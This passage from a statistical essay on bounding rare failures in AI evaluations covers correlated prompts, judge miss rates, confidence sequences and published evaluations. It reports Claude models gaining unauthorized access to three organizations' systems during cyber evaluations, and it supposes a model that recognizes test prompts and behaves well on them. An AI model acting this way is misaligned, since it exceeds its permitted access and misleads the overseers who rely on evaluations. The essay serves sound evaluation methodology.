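More answers to the same prompts can't make up for too few prompts. If the million runs are 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the prompt determines whether the model fails, they are only as informative as 10,000 runs. The zero-failure bound then rises from 0.000003 to 0.0003.

The usual correction for correlated answers divides the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every output as independent would have overstated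 one effective sample size by a factor of more than 100.

The correlation ρ is hard to estimate for rare failures. When no run fails, every score is zero, so the data contain no information about ρ. The clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends are also zero. An evaluator could use the ρ estimated from a more common failure, but the bound would still depend on how the clustering is modeled. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect suggests a bound of 0.000033, while a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution, gives 0.000013.

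The bound of 0.0003 requires only that the prompts be independent, and doesn't depend on ρ or such a model. It can't be lowered without a further assumption, because if three in every 10,000 possible prompts always cause a failure, a sample of 10,000 will include none of them about 5% of the time. If the prompts come from 50 templates and the template determines the outcome, the effective sample size is 50 and the bound rises to 0.058.

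Published counts can leave it unclear whether the unit is a prompt or a response. The 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, reported harmful responses in four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. If each of the four prompts produced one to five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Nobody can read a million transcripts, so evaluators usually have a language model judge them. Let s be the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard relation

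share of runs flagged = s × r + f × (1 − r).

If the judge misses 20% of failures and never raises a false alarm, a million runs without a flag show only that 0.8 × r is at most 0.000003, so r is at most 0.00000375. The evaluator also has to estimate s, the share of failures the judge catches. If the judge catches 80 of 100 known failures, s could be as low as 0.71, and allowing for this raises the bound on r to 0.0000052.

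False alarms add review work. At one per thousand runs, a million runs yield about 1,000 flagged cases. If people review all of them and find no real failure, the bound remains 0.00000375. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms instead of reviewing the cases gives a much looser bound, because the actual number typically varies by about 32 between evaluations. With exactly 1,000 flags, the bound would be 0.000067 even if the evaluator knew s and f perfectly.

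*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit on the failure rate to account for the judge's errors. Here, a failure limit of 0.00001 becomes a flag limit of 0.001008. Even a system that never fails would be flagged at a rate of 0.001, so it would take about 42 million runs to have an even chance of showing that the system is under the limit, whereas 300,000 would be enough with a perfect judge.

Asking the same judge again barely helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Evaluators also cannot assume that a judge's error rates carry over to a new system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these rates can depend on the transcripts the judge reads. If the judge catches 80% of an old agent's failures but only 20% of a new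 agent's subtler ones, the bound is 0.000015.

The same paper recommends auditing a random sample of runs to guard against a bad judge, though a good judge is still needed. If people check 100,000 randomly chosen runs and find no failures, that audit alone gives an upper bound of 0.00003 on the failure rate.

For mean harm, the severity of the failures a judge misses matters more than their number. A judge that misses only the million-dollar failures of refund agent B, described earlier, catches 99.9% of all failures but misses 99.9% of the harm.

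The judge can also give the wrong score to failures it catches. If true harm may be up to twice the recorded score, a bound on mean harm doubles, and a bound on the pth moment of recorded scores must be multiplied by 2^p. Any claim about harm above 100 must then include every run scored above 50. In the running example with tail index 1.5, scores above 50 are 2.8 times as common as scores above 100.

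### Stopping when the result looks good

In an earlier example, extending a test once after a failure raised the chance of wrongly passing a model from 5% to 7.6%. Checking more often raises it further. Suppose an evaluator recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound after every run and stops as soon as it excludes failure rates above 0.00001. If the true rate is 0.00001, the model has about a 12% chance of passing within the first million runs. If the evaluator keeps testing indefinitely, the model is certain to pass eventually, because random variation will at some point make the observed failure rate low enough.

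*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a confidence sequence for evaluators who stop according to the results. For an upper bound, this is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … such that

P(Uₙ ≥ r for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

Since all the bounds hold together with this probability, the evaluator can stop at any time and report the current one.

A simple method is to divide the allowed error probability, δ, among the checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the nth check an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these sum to δ over all n. With this schedule, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate after a million clean runs is 0.000031 if every run is followed by a check, and 0.0000081 if there are ten checks, one every 100,000 runs.

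A running product is more efficient. Let r₀ be the rate to exclude and r₁ a lower rate chosen in advance. Start at 1, multiply by (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀) after each clean run, and multiply by r₁/r₀ after each failure. If the true rate is r₀ or higher, no step raises the product's expected value. Ville's inequality then implies that the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This is because its expected value is still at most 1 if we stop the first time it reaches 20, so Markov's inequality applies. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) bases its main results on Ville's inequality.

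If r₀ is 0.00001 and r₁ is 0.000001, the evaluator can check after every run and stop after 333,000 clean runs, only 11% more than a fixed test requires. Each failure adds 256,000 runs to the number required.

Wang and Ramdas construct confidence sequences for the mean of heavy-tailed data by extending Catoni's estimator, which reduces the influence of large scores. Suppose the variance is at most v, and let ψ be Catoni's function from the earlier section. Before each run i, the evaluator chooses a scale λᵢ. After n runs, the upper bound on mean harm is the largest m for which

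ψ(λ₁(X₁ − m)) + … + ψ(λₙ(Xₙ − m)) ≥ −v(λ₁² + … + λₙ²)/2 − ln(1/δ).

To see why this works, let μ be the true mean and u = λᵢ(Xᵢ − μ). By the definition of ψ, exp(−ψ(u)) is at most 1 − u + u²/2. The expectation of exp(−ψ(u)) is therefore at most 1 + λᵢ²v/2, which is at most exp(λᵢ²v/2). If we divide each factor exp(−ψ(u)) by exp(λᵢ²v/2) and multiply the results, the expected value of the running product never rises, so Ville's inequality applies again.

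When the variance is infinite, Wang and Ramdas replace the squares with pth powers, where p is between 1 and 2, and assume an upper bound on E|X − μ|^p. They demonstrate this version with p = 1.5 on Pareto data with tail index 1.8.

In simulations with 800 heavy-tailed observations, the error rate of Catoni's ordinary 95% interval soon exceeded 5% when the interval was recomputed after every observation. The confidence sequences kept their error rate within 5%. Dividing the allowed error among ordinary Catoni intervals was also valid, but this approach needed 880 observations to reach a conclusion that the new confidence-sequence method reached after 246.

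The extra protection widens the margin only slightly if the evaluator roughly knows how long the test will last. For tail index 2.5 and v = 0.00005, a sequence tuned for a million runs has a margin of about 0.0000173 at a million runs, the same as a fixed-sample bound. At 100,000 or ten million runs, its margin is about 74% wider than with a bound planned for that many runs.

Confidence sequences still require a tail assumption. Wang and Ramdas say a variance limit is easier to verify than a light tail, but they cite the Bahadur–Savage theorem to explain why the limit must be known in advance.

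### From a million runs to a billion uses

A million clean runs do not rule out a failure rate of 0.000003, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The other problems raise this bound. Suppose the million runs are 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Suppose also that the judge misses every failure on 20% of the prompts that cause failures, and that the model recognizes 41.1% of the remaining failure-causing prompts as tests and passes them. The bound is then about 0.00064, or 640,000 failures in a billion uses.

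Releasing a system gradually provides more evidence. If the first ten million uses contain no failure, the bound falls to 300 failures per billion uses. But someone has to notice any failures, and real people bear any harm they cause.

### What published evaluations support

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. TechSpot reports that the three incidents involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a run is involved in such an incident is about 1 in 12,000. Counting each incident once lowers the bound to 1 in 18,000.

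The first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident among them. It also reports that a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would give an upper bound of about 1 in 53 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the bound from the three incidents in the first search.

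The larger scan included many non-cyber evaluations and training environments, so its low rate is weak evidence about the rate in cyber evaluations with internet access. The scan first searched for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this search flagged. The bound holds only if both stages catch every incident or someone measures how many they miss.

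Clustering is an even bigger problem, because all four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If the environment determines the outcome, the sample size is the number of independently built environments. To bound the risk in the next misconfigured environment, we would need to know how many misconfigured environments there were and how many runs in each were connected.

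Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its executive summary that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The statement doesn't include the number of attempts, so it can't support a numerical bound by itself. At 95% confidence, ten independent campaigns without a success would give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, a hundred would give 3%, and a thousand would give 0.3%. Readers would also need to know how much time and access the attackers had, and how often the same attackers find jailbreaks that are known to exist.

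In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur, who works at a security company, found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

### A checklist

1. State the claim: a failure rate, an exceedance rate at a named severity, or mean harm. Name the users, tools and model version it covers.
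2. For mean harm, fix a cap before seeing any scores, and give the evidence for whatever is assumed about harm beyond it.
3. Decide what counts as one independent trial, such as a prompt, a template or a whole attack campaign.
4. Fix the number of trials, or choose a confidence sequence and its settings.
5. Draw the trials from the traffic the claim covers. Otherwise, justify a limit on how much more common any prompt is in use.
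6. Try the procedure on a model with a known failure, and check whether cues that reveal the test change the behavior of the model under evaluation.
7. Measure the judge's miss rate on failures like this system's, review every flagged run, and audit a random sample of the rest.
8. Compute the bound from the number of independent trials, then correct it for missed failures and for errors in severity.
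9. Multiply the bound by the expected number of uses, and compare the result with the number of failures or the amount of harm that would be acceptable.
10. Publish the exact counts and assumptions, and say which changes would require a new evaluation, such as a new model version, a new tool or a widely shared jailbreak.
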